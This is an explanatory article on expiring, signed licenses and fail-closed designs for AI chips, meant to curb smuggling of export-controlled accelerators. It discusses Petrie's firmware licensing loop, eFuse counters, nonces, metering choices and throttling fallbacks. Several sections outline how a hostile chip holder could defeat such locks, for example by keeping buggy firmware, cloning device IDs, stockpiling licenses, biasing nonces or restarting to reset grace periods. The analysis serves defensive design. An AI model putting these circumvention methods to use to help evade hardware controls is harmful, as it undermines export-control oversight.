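# Expiring licenses and fail-closed designs for AI chips in an adversary's hands

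## What is an expiring license for an AI chip, and whom must it stop?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example. An expiring license is a digitally signed message that lets one particular chip do a limited amount of work. After that the chip needs a new message, and without one it stops or slows down. Whoever grants the messages is the issuer, which could be the manufacturer, a regulator or several governments acting together. (An export license is something else: a government's permission to ship goods abroad, which has no hold on the goods once they arrive.)

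American policy researchers proposed expiring licenses in early 2024 to keep some control over chips after their sale. This is difficult because the party the license should restrain owns the building where the chip is kept. How serious the difficulty is depends heavily on who that party is.

### Chips that move after the sale

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls apply when a seller ships a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they rely on somebody being able to check later who uses the chip and for what, and to notice when it passes through a third country. The controls themselves provide no way to do either.

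In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen call it "indisputable" that chips reach unauthorized countries, including China, though nobody knows the exact volume. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because much of the smuggling may go undetected, and Epoch AI's model allows for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* are consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026) traced smuggling routes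 that were still active this September, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were going to China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he also said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

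Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity three weeks after Washington blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Suppliers then shipped it billions of dollars' worth of chips without an export license, because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, Huang said, the company had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes in its data centers (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Even then, McGuire writes, chips reportedly kept arriving from other Nvidia customers. A US rule of November 2026 now requires export licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia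 and several other countries, but officials make this decision, too, only once, before the chip leaves.

An expiring license would let the issuer decide at each renewal whether a chip can stay in use. When Megaspeed discouraged inspection, Nvidia could only refuse to sell it more chips. With expiring licenses, Nvidia could also have refused to renew the licenses for the chips Megaspeed already had. But a front company can keep requesting licenses for chips it has sent elsewhere, and forward each license to the chips' new location. The issuer therefore needs some other reason to refuse renewal, such as suspicion raised by an inspection or a check on the chip's location.

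### Why permission has to run out

A remote off switch, which lets a chip work by default until it receives a signal to stop, fails against an adversary who holds the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. The holder can block the signal by unplugging the network cable and keeping the chip in a metal-lined room.

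Petrie's alternative is a dead man's switch, named after the train control that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The chip works only while it keeps receiving permission. Shielding the chip from messages now hurts the holder, because the chip needs them to keep working. Restarting the chip does not help either, because in Petrie's design the usage allowance, which counts permitted work, returns to zero at every start.

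A chip does not need a live connection to receive a license. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a license can reach an isolated chip on a physical drive. Such a scheme is usually called offline licensing, a term that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses for a mechanism that gives each chip a finite budget of computation and requires outside authorization for more.

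When authorization is missing, a control can fail open or fail closed. If the payment system in a parking garage breaks down, a barrier that fails open goes up and lets everyone drive out for free, while one that fails closed stays down and traps drivers who would have paid along with the cheats. A chip with a remote off switch fails open, since it keeps working if it receives no signal. A chip with an expiring license fails closed, so honest users can lose the use of their chips when the issuer is slow or unreachable.

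Once blocking messages no longer helps, a holder without a license has to defeat the check, which could mean forging a license, reusing an old one, or changing the chip so that it no longer requires one.

### The security features involved

Digital signatures guard against forgery. The issuer keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each license. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one. A chip therefore needs only the public key to verify licenses, and an attacker who reads that key out of the circuit still cannot forge one.

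In the versions that manufacturers could introduce soonest, the license is checked by the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls how the hardware behaves. An owner who could replace the firmware could install a version without the check. Secure boot guards against this by verifying the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at start-up and refusing to run anything without a valid one. But old firmware also has a valid signature, and it may contain a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed, or date from before the license check existed. Rollback protection therefore uses a version counter that can only go up, so that the chip rejects anything older.

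In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or state, which the issuer can read before deciding whether to renew the license. The chip needs its own private key to do this, and anyone who extracts that key can sign false statements in the chip's name.

### Two reports from January 2024

Two American research organizations published the idea within ten days of each other, starting with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that export controls must be very broad to be effective, which harms US chip companies and makes the controls hard to enforce. They proposed enforcing some of the policy on the chip itself. A hardened "security module" would block the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require it, a current operating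 license.

Aarne, Fist and Withers saw expiring licenses as an extension of existing technology. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. The iPhone, for instance, uses them to block unauthorized applications. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested introducing the licenses in stages. Companies could start with a firmware license on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Next would come tamper-evident chips, on which an attack leaves lasting traces, for settings that inspectors can visit occasionally. Only later generations would approach full "tamper-proofing", which would reduce the need for inspections. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security.

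The second report, RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), had a narrower starting point. It looked for technical solutions that would exempt chips from the export categories they would otherwise fall under, on the reasoning that a chip might be safe to sell if its seller could still restrain it. It discussed two mechanisms, offline licensing and the "Fixed Set". The Fixed Set would allow fast communication only within a group of chips authorized in advance, so that buyers could not assemble them into a larger cluster.

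Kulp and colleagues also looked at the security features the H100 already has. According to Ansari's summary, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and the chip has secure boot and can produce attestations. But Nvidia designed these features for clouds in which several customers share the hardware, and the RAND report warns that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A cloud company has a commercial interest in keeping such protections intact, while someone whose licenses have stopped coming has a strong interest in breaking them.

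Later authors extended the proposal beyond export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a pause button that governments or international bodies could use to halt AI development that needs a lot of computation, even after the chips are installed. As of April 2026, Ansari still classed built-in off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

### What "physical access" can mean

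Security engineers often treat physical access as a single condition: either the attacker can touch the device or not. For AI chips this is too coarse, since nearly everyone whom a license might restrain has the chip in hand. CNAS instead sorted the situations by how much an attacker will spend and how much it fears being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reproduces the definitions:

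- In a *minimally adversarial* context, attackers "do not spend much on attacks" and are "very averse to being discovered".
- In a *covertly adversarial* context, they are more willing to spend substantial resources but "still want to avoid being caught".
- In an *openly adversarial* context, they will spend "very significant resources" and are "indifferent to this being discovered".

Petrie considers two attackers. The primary one is a well-funded non-state group that wants to unlock chips covertly and at scale, such as a clandestine project with hardware expertise and a budget of $1 billion. The "ambitious" threat model is a nation-state that has the chips and attacks them overtly. It may have helped design or manufacture them, may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and may already own the tools for sophisticated physical attacks. In both cases, Petrie aims to prevent the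 unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so an attacker who unlocks a handful in a laboratory has not defeated the system.

Ansari's three tiers of attacker differ mainly in technique. Commercial actors who want to avoid fees or reporting duties will mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak secure boot or a mistake in the license-validation code. Current defenses, if well enforced, can in principle handle these attacks. Well-resourced non-state actors can add some physical attacks using commercially available equipment, such as inferring secrets from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage at the right moment to make a check go wrong. Nation-states have semiconductor laboratories where specialists can open the package, probe the wiring and edit individual circuits with an ion beam. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to do this to thousands of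 chips one at a time, and worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run.

The three schemes do not match exactly, but they line up roughly like this:

| Who holds the chip | CNAS's context | Petrie's attacker | Ansari's tier | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reports | Minimally adversarial | None | Commercial | Small budget, fear of discovery |
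| A clandestine billion-dollar project | Covertly adversarial | Primary | Non-state | Fear of discovery, effort per chip |
| A state secretly breaking an agreement | Covertly adversarial | None | Nation-state | Fear of discovery, effort per chip |
| A state openly unlocking chips it holds | Openly adversarial | "Ambitious" | Nation-state | Effort per chip |

Ansari's scheme puts the two kinds of state in the same tier, so it recommends the same standard of security against both. Circumvention by a state should be detectable, on the model of International Atomic Energy Agency nuclear inspections, while for commercial and non-state attackers it should cost more than compliance. Detectability is a sensible standard for a state that has signed an agreement and wants to appear to keep it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that a license in firmware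 alone is very unlikely to hold against a state, but that security cameras and other tamper-evident measures might make up for this. However, cameras help only if someone can install them and the state cares what they record.

The hard case is the state in the last row. It has the chips in its own laboratories, admits no inspectors, can take its time, and does not mind being found out, so evidence of tampering is of little use against it. This case is plausible. A smuggler has to hide from American investigators, but Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so there is little need for secrecy once the chips are there.

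The effort needed to unlock each chip matters because so many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 466,000 individual chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. If a similar number of future chips were smuggled and all carried licenses, a method that needs fresh laboratory work on each one would leave most of them locked. But if a state could find a flaw once and exploit it on every chip of the same model, it could unlock them all.

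## How does a chip check a license and use it up?

Whether an attacker could find such a flaw depends on what the chip does with a license. The CNAS and RAND reports described offline licensing only in outline. Three months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It adds no circuits. The license check is code that relies on security features many chips already have.

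The firmware design dates from April 2024, before the hardware version that Petrie published in September 2025, in which thousands of small circuits on the chip check licenses themselves. Nobody appears to have published a working prototype of the firmware version since. A year after the first paper, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wrote in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that such firmware "may be possible" for existing accelerators. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) still lists firmware licensing as a proposal.

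### From the license file to the halt

A license in Petrie's design is a small file with three pieces of information and a signature. The device ID identifies the one chip that may use the license. The license ID is a serial number that increases with each new license. The usage allowance is a number of clock cycles, which are ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The issuer signs all three together, so nobody can raise the allowance or change the device ID without invalidating the signature.

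Once secure boot has accepted the firmware, the chip works through a loop:

1. It looks for a license in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.
2. It checks the license. The device ID must match the chip's own, and the license ID must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must fit the issuer's public key.
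3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computation until it arrives.
4. If a license passes, the chip records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
5. The meter runs down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

An owner who has stored several licenses in advance will hardly notice when one runs out, because the chip finds the next one and keeps running.

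The issuer's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. If an attacker replaced that key with their own so that the chip would accept licenses they had signed, the change would invalidate the manufacturer's signature, and secure boot would reject the firmware. The chip therefore doesn't need separate protected storage for the key, but the license check can be no stronger than secure boot.

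The chip compares each license only with the highest ID used so far, so it doesn't need to keep a list of used licenses. But this means licenses work only in order, so a chip that used license 8 before license 7 could never use license 7.

### How long a license lasts

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip at 1.7 GHz runs 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the license lasts 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL (2024), a version of the H100 on a plug-in card, lists a base speed of 1.08 GHz and a boost speed of 1.785 GHz. The same license would last 10.7 days at the base speed and 6.5 days at the boost speed.

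A restart clears the allowance in this design too, so an owner who restarts a chip two days into a 6.8-day license loses almost five days of permitted use. To keep the remainder through a restart, the chip would need memory that it can update as the number changes but that the owner cannot rewrite.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* sketches ways to build such a counter. Saving every change to flash memory would be too slow and would wear the memory out. The chip could instead save the count once an hour and use a capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, to save it one last time when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could count a fixed amount of use at every start, so that the owner gains nothing by cutting the power just before a save. Either way, the designer has to keep the owner from writing an earlier value back into the flash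 memory.

The issuer also has to decide how many licenses to give a chip at once. If a chip has one 6.8-day license in use and none in reserve, it will stop within a week after the issuer refuses to renew. With four more in reserve, it could run for up to 34 days. The reserve keeps honest owners' chips running when the issuer is slow or unreachable, but it gives a dishonest owner the same extra days.

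### Keeping one license from working twice

The owner can copy a license file as often as they like. The signature shows that the issuer granted the license but not whether it has already been used, so the chip needs another way to check for reuse.

The simplest way to prevent reuse is the record of used IDs in step 4, which works only if the owner cannot alter it. Outsiders can usually write to standard flash memory, so an owner could set the record back to an earlier number. If the chip signed the record, the owner could no longer make up a number, but they could still copy the whole memory before using a license and restore it afterward. The old record would still have a valid signature, so the chip would accept the same license again.

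A one-way counter prevents this, because the owner cannot restore an earlier state. Many chips contain eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can blow electrically but not repair. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses to count licenses, with the same kind of counter that rollback protection already uses for firmware versions. In the simplest scheme, each license uses up one fuse. An ordinary binary counter would not work, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, and a blown fuse cannot go back to 0.

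Fuses can therefore run out. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If 100 spare bits have to cover five years, each license has to last about 18 days, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles at 1.7 GHz. With 10 spare bits, each license would have to last half a year. Weekly licenses over the same period would take about 260 bits.

Even these figures hold only if the chip never restarts. A restart erases the current license, so the chip has to use another fuse for the next one. A chip that restarted every week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years, however long its licenses lasted.

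A new chip could include more bits. In the 2025 hardware design, Petrie calculates that about 2,000 would be enough for a new license every day for five years. Those bits are antifuses, which start out open and become permanently connected when written. Writing them takes a high voltage from outside the license-checking circuit, and an attacker may be able to disable that supply. So the circuit would have to confirm that the bit had changed before crediting the license.

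Nonces remove the need for the record. At start-up the chip generates a random number, the nonce, and puts it in a request, which the owner passes to the issuer. The issuer signs a license for that request only. After a restart the chip generates a different number, which the old license doesn't match. Petrie offers this as the fallback for chips without suitable memory.

But the chip then depends on the issuer at every start. A data center without an internet connection would have to carry each request out and each license back in, whereas it only has to carry ordinary licenses in. The chip also needs a good source of random numbers. Petrie's hardware design uses 128-bit nonces. A chip that requested two licenses a day for five years would use 3,650 of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old license is about 1 in 10³⁵.

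These odds hold only if the numbers are random. If an attacker biased the generator so that only 16 of the bits varied, there would be 65,536 possible nonces. An owner with 100 saved licenses could then keep restarting the chip until an old nonce came up again, which would take about 650 attempts on average. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. If they are independent, the attacker has to bias every one.

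### Time, cycles or operations

The word "expiring" suggests a date, but Petrie's licenses have none. They run out through use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reproduces a list from the RAND report of things a chip could meter, including time, energy and data transfers. Each of the main candidates gives the owner a different way to stretch a license:

| What the chip meters | What it measures | How an owner could stretch a license |
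|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | How long ago the license began | Slow the clock or cut its power |
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | Switch the chip on only when there is plenty of work |
| Arithmetic operations | How much computation the chip has done | Use arithmetic units that the meter misses |
| Memory transfers | How much data has moved in and out of memory | Choose work that reuses data already on the chip |
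| Energy | How hard the chip has been working | Run the chip more slowly, which takes less energy per operation |

A date would be the most natural basis for expiry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that a chip with a real-time clock could reject any license after a certain day, which would also deal with owners who save up licenses. But the chip can only track time by counting the ticks of an oscillator, whose rate changes with temperature and power supply, and the owner controls both. If the clock loses power completely, the chip cannot measure how long it was off.

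The chip could get the date over the network, but the owner also controls the network and could replay an old time message. A signed time message with a fresh nonce would prevent this, but a chip that can complete that exchange could request a new license instead.

A license measured in clock cycles is harder for an owner to stretch than one measured in real time. If an owner makes a separate real-time clock run at half speed, the chip can keep computing at full speed and do twice as much work before the license runs out. But if the meter counts the same clock that drives the arithmetic, slowing that clock slows the computation by just as much, and the owner gets no extra work from the license. Petrie chose cycles partly because any AI chip can count them and because they closely track time in use, which is easy to write rules about. AI chips also probably have several clocks, which firmware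 could compare to detect tampering.

A cycle count is a poor measure of what the chip has done. Idle cycles use up the license as fast as busy ones, and cycles spent training a model count the same as cycles spent running one. Newer chips also tend to do more work per cycle, so the issuer would have to set a different allowance for each type of chip. These problems matter less if the only aim is to switch chips on or off, as it was for Petrie.

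Counting operations makes more sense if the rules concern amounts of computation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a national regulator or treaty body would set a quota of floating-point operations, and the chip would count them. But AI chips can also multiply matrices in their integer units, so a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss some of the work. Most AI chips already have performance counters that do this kind of counting, but the user can reset them because they are meant to help programmers find out why a program is slow.

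A quota on each chip also doesn't limit a whole training run by itself. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 chips share a run of that size, each does only 10²¹ operations. No single chip's usage would look unusual, so the issuer would have to track how many licenses it gives each owner and ask what the chips are doing together.

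### Flaws that need no laboratory

Some attacks on Petrie's design, such as interfering with the wires that carry the meter's signal, require tools and manual skill. Others exploit the logic of the scheme and are potentially worse because they are easy to repeat.

Firmware written before the license check was added is the most obvious example. Rollback protection blocks it only after someone raises the lowest version number that the chip accepts. The manufacturer can do this at the factory. On a chip already sold, the owner has to do it when installing the licensing firmware, and Petrie recommends checking the result through attestation.

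A bug in the licensing firmware is harder to deal with. Suppose version 5 has a flaw that lets the owner skip the license check, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 6. Honest owners install version 6 and raise the minimum version their chips will accept. But a chip whose minimum is still 5 will accept version 5 indefinitely. The issuer can refuse to renew its licenses until the owner updates, but a chip that no longer checks licenses does not need renewals. An adversary who never installs updates can therefore exploit any bug that was in the firmware on the day the chip arrived, even if the manufacturer finds it a week later.

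Petrie proposes finding the bugs first by testing every release thoroughly and having outside researchers attack the design. Manufacturers could also pay researchers who privately report flaws, which would give manufacturers a financial reason to get the firmware right. These precautions are sensible but cannot show that no bugs remain.

If an owner could give thousands of chips in a data center the same ID, each would accept the same license file, because the ID would match and no chip would have a record of using the file before. Each chip therefore needs a unique ID that is very hard to change. If the manufacturer has not provided one, Petrie suggests generating a random ID and storing it in secure memory. The owner must be able to read this ID to include it in the license request, but reading it does no harm.

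An owner might also find a way to use the chip that avoids the usage check. If the firmware compared the meter with the allowance only when a program started, a program that ran for months would need only one license. Petrie recommends tying the check to operations that happen constantly and are hard to disable. Petrie has no general defense against attacks on the halting mechanism itself, because the defense depends on how the manufacturer builds the mechanism. If the chip cross-checks several meters, a mismatch must also have a consequence, such as loss of the remaining allowance, or the owner could ignore it.

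Stockpiling takes no technical skill. Licenses without a date stay valid indefinitely, so an owner who expects the issuer to refuse new ones can save them. Suppose the issuer sends a 6.8-day license every week, but the chip runs only every other week. After a year the owner has 26 unused licenses, enough to run the chip for almost six months after the issuer stops sending them.

To prevent this, the issuer could grant more licenses only after receiving a signed attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The reserve then cannot exceed what the issuer intended, as long as the owner has not extracted the chip's signing key.

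Nonces help too, because they stop the owner from saving a license for use after a restart. But in Petrie's hardware design, each new license adds to the chip's existing allowance. An owner could keep the chip switched on and request one license after another, so the issuer would still have to limit how often it grants them.

### What the H100 already has

Petrie rated firmware verification with rollback protection as highly important, along with non-volatile memory that an attacker would struggle to change. A chip could do without a record of used licenses if it requested a new license at every start. Petrie rated attestation, redundant meters and tamper protection as of medium importance. The rating for attestation looks low for chips that may end up with a hostile owner, because without attestation the issuer has to trust the owner's claim that the minimum firmware version has gone up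 and the old licenses are gone.

Nvidia's brief for the H100 NVL describes a security component called the CEC, which checks the card's firmware before the GPU can start from it. The CEC also provides rollback protection, remote attestation and a way to revoke compromised keys. In a separate description of the H100's security, Nvidia says this chip generation, Hopper, added a root of trust on the GPU itself. A root of trust is a built-in circuit that the other checks depend on.

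Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of the company's secure computing mode that once a Hopper system has firmware 1.8.0 or later, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This does not establish whether the hardware would refuse the older firmware.

The brief does not mention any spare secure memory. Petrie infers that the H100 must have some, since rollback protection needs a safe place to store the minimum version, but public documents do not show how much is free. The 100 spare bits are only an illustration. If the H100 has 300 spare bits, existing chips could count weekly licenses for five years. If it has none, the firmware would have to use nonces, and every restart would require a reply from the issuer.

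### Reaching the chips already sold

The manufacturer can install the licensing firmware and set rollback protection on new chips before they leave the factory. Adding licensing to chips already in use is harder because the owner has to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law, or make it a condition of easier export approval for the owner's next purchase. Manufacturers could also make the warranty depend on it.

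These incentives work on cloud companies that want to buy more chips and keep their warranties. They have little effect on someone who bought smuggled chips, who can keep the old firmware because nothing in the chip forces an update. The old firmware never checks for a license, so the scheme largely fails to cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

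Some older chips would also be harder to supervise, even with a willing owner. During a shortage of CEC parts, Nvidia sold CEC-free versions of the 80-gigabyte A100 and other cards from Ampere, the generation before Hopper. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. They might be able to run licensing firmware, but the issuer could not use firmware attestation to confirm that the owner had installed it.

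In day-to-day operation, Petrie would have the regulator decide who gets licenses and sign them, and the manufacturer distribute them from its existing servers. Petrie would not let manufacturers decide, since they might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. An owner whose chips have no internet connection could collect their device IDs and send them to the regulator through a website or even by email. The regulator could ask for the chips' location and purpose at the same time.

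Petrie's timetable, like the rest of the design, dates from April 2024. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and in the best case 12 months until the firmware was running on both new and previously sold chips. Petrie called the development times rough because the necessary details of the chips are not public. The estimates were based partly on Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Those were probably more complicated to develop, because the firmware had to tell mining apart from other work, which a license check doesn't need to do.

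The 12 months ended in spring 2025, apparently without any manufacturer releasing such firmware. This is only weak evidence against the technical estimate, which assumed that a manufacturer would start the work immediately.

Petrie expected a more secure hardware version to arrive with new chips in two to four years. It could use the same license format, so a regulator that had started with firmware could keep its approval process. But new chips will have limited effect while many older ones are still in use. Petrie and Aarne later estimated that it would take one to four years to add built-in controls to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become too weak to matter in the most advanced AI development.

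The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If manufacturers started this month, the changeover would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly than it has so far, because older chips would remain a significant share of it for longer.

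## What should a chip do when its license runs out?

A chip running the firmware Petrie designed halts completely once it uses up its last license. Other proposals are milder. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, an unlicensed chip would either shut down or keep working at reduced capacity. According to Ansari, chips in RAND's scheme would drop to 1% of their computing performance.

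Whatever the response, it hits honest and dishonest owners alike, because the chip detects only that no license has arrived.

| Response | What a cut-off attacker keeps | What an honest owner loses in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Nothing, until they break the lock | All work on the chip until a license arrives |
| Fallback to 1% | The work of one chip for every 100 they hold | Almost all useful work |
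| Loss of fast networking | Full speed on work that fits on one chip or a small group | Large training runs and models too big for one chip |
| Permanent disablement | Spare parts | The chip itself |

### Slower chips and isolated chips

RAND's fallback would leave an attacker very little computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China were equal to 660,000 H100s. At 1% of their normal performance, they would have equaled only 6,600, and their owners would have had to house and connect all of the chips to get that much.

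Honest owners would not get much from the 1% either, beyond checking that the chip works and installing the next license. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, so one chip with a late license could hold up thousands of licensed ones.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* tests gentler restrictions on a simulated Nvidia A100. They limit the memory that supplies data to the arithmetic units and leave the units themselves unchanged. The best candidates reduced performance by up to 80%, but the effect depended on the work. Shrinking the chip's L2 cache, a pool of fast memory, to an eighth of its size slowed a language model's processing of a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of the answer but hardly affected prompt processing. A chip with only one of these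 restrictions would let an owner without a valid license do the other kind of work at almost full speed.

Even if a chip combined them so that all work slowed by 80%, the attacker would keep 20 times as much computing power as under RAND's scheme, equal to 132,000 H100s for the same smuggled stock. The designers were mainly concerned with an AI model that misbehaves on an honest owner's chips, where slowing it down gives people time to investigate. They assume that nobody can alter the circuits, which an attacking state would certainly try to do.

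A chip could also keep its full speed but lose its fast connections to other chips. Ansari describes a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to limit communication outside an authorized group of chips to less than 1 GB per second. An unlicensed chip could apply the same limit. It would still run any model that fits on it, so an attacker with thousands of chips could run thousands of copies of it.

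The limit might not prevent training for long, either. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, using methods that exchange data less often. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 GB and takes 20 seconds to send at 1 GB per second. If the groups exchanged copies every half hour, they would spend about 1% of the time on transfers. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without stopping legitimate scientific computing.

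Permanently disabling a chip when its license runs out would stop an attacker from unlocking it later. If chips only halt, a state with 100,000 of them can store them until it finds a flaw or steals a key. But a license that counts clock cycles does not run out while the chip is switched off, so the state could leave most of its chips unpowered and risk only the few it experiments on.

If chips disabled themselves permanently when their licenses expired, an honest owner could lose a whole data center after one missed license delivery. Ansari describes designs that blow fuses to disable a chip permanently, but they do so in response to physical intrusion, not an expired license. Petrie warns that even a reversible halt would become permanent if someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys.

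### What Nvidia and Intel have sold

Nvidia already sells software that slows a GPU down when there is no license. The software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one server, share a physical GPU. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full speed with or without a license. After 20 minutes without one, the software caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap falls to three frames per second and CUDA stops working. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says the restrictions end when the machine gets a license.

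Nvidia used to be stricter. An early version of the *GRID Licensing User Guide* describes unlicensed virtual GPUs that were limited to three frames per second from the start. The later grace period presumably spares paying customers whose license server is briefly down.

The grace period also starts again whenever the virtual machine restarts. In *Throttled Performance After Set Amount of Time* (2024), a post on a forum for the virtualization software Proxmox, a user describes graphics that dropped from 60 to 15 frames per second after almost exactly 20 minutes and stayed slow until the next restart. If an AI chip had the same grace period and took two minutes to restart, an owner without a license could use it at full speed for 20 out of every 22 minutes, or 91% of the time. Petrie's chips avoid this because they start with an allowance of zero.

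The user in that post had set up the virtual GPUs with an unofficial unlocking tool, which evidently didn't remove the time limit. So users have got around some of Nvidia's restrictions, which is unsurprising when the checks run in software on the owner's computer. For some uses, Nvidia relies on the contract alone to enforce its licenses, and its standard status command shows the product as licensed even if the machine hasn't obtained a license. Nvidia can tolerate some unlicensed use because most of its customers are companies that would rather pay than breach a contract.

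The scheme is still in use. Nvidia last updated its licensing documentation on November 5, 2026, and under its newer guide, some licenses are still enforced by software and others only by contract.

Nvidia's licensing also causes trouble for paying customers. When someone powers off a temporary virtual machine without shutting it down properly, its license stays reserved for seven days. Nvidia warns that automated test systems can use up all of a customer's licenses this way. Nvidia also withdrew support for its old license server, and warned in its release notes that customers who upgraded their software without moving their licenses to the new system could not obtain any. If an AI chip halted completely without a license, such problems would be much more expensive.

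Intel On Demand processors, by contrast, ran normally without a license, and customers could pay to activate extra features. The system had several parts of an offline licensing scheme. Intel's documentation (2022) describes an identification number for each processor and meters that record how long features have been in use. The processor could also produce signed attestations covering the licenses and the meters.

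RAND's report of January 2024, as Ansari summarizes it, compared its own scheme to Intel's On Demand and called that product commercially viable. But Intel archived the project's public repository in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that the company was ending the program. Intel had offered On Demand on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 doesn't have it, and suggests that Intel dropped it because it was unpopular.

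Nobody appears to have published a way around On Demand, but that is weak evidence that the lock was strong. An owner who didn't pay still had a working processor, and so had little reason to break the lock. The owner of an AI chip that halts without a license would have a much stronger reason.

### Hardware that wears out

A chip could also enforce a limit by physically wearing out. *Lemonade from Lemons* (2017) gives the example of a phone whose owner logs in up to 50 times a day for five years, or 91,250 times. The key that decrypts the phone's storage can be retrieved only through hardware that breaks after about that many uses. A thief who tries one password after another will almost certainly destroy the hardware before finding the right one.

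Tiny mechanical switches vary widely in how long they last, which makes it hard to guarantee the owner enough uses without giving a thief many more. For example, a simple design for a connection that works only a limited number of times would need about 4 billion switches. Spreading the secret across the switches redundantly, so that losing a few does not matter, reduces this to about 800,000.

If such switches took part in an accelerator's calculations, at 1.7 billion cycles per second, they would reach 91,250 uses and wear out in about 54 microseconds. They could count licenses instead, but Petrie's antifuses already do this with about 2,000 bits. Slower forms of wear, such as the gradual movement of metal atoms in a wire that carries current, could in principle measure months of use. But heat speeds up this wear, so the owner could slow it by cooling the chip more.

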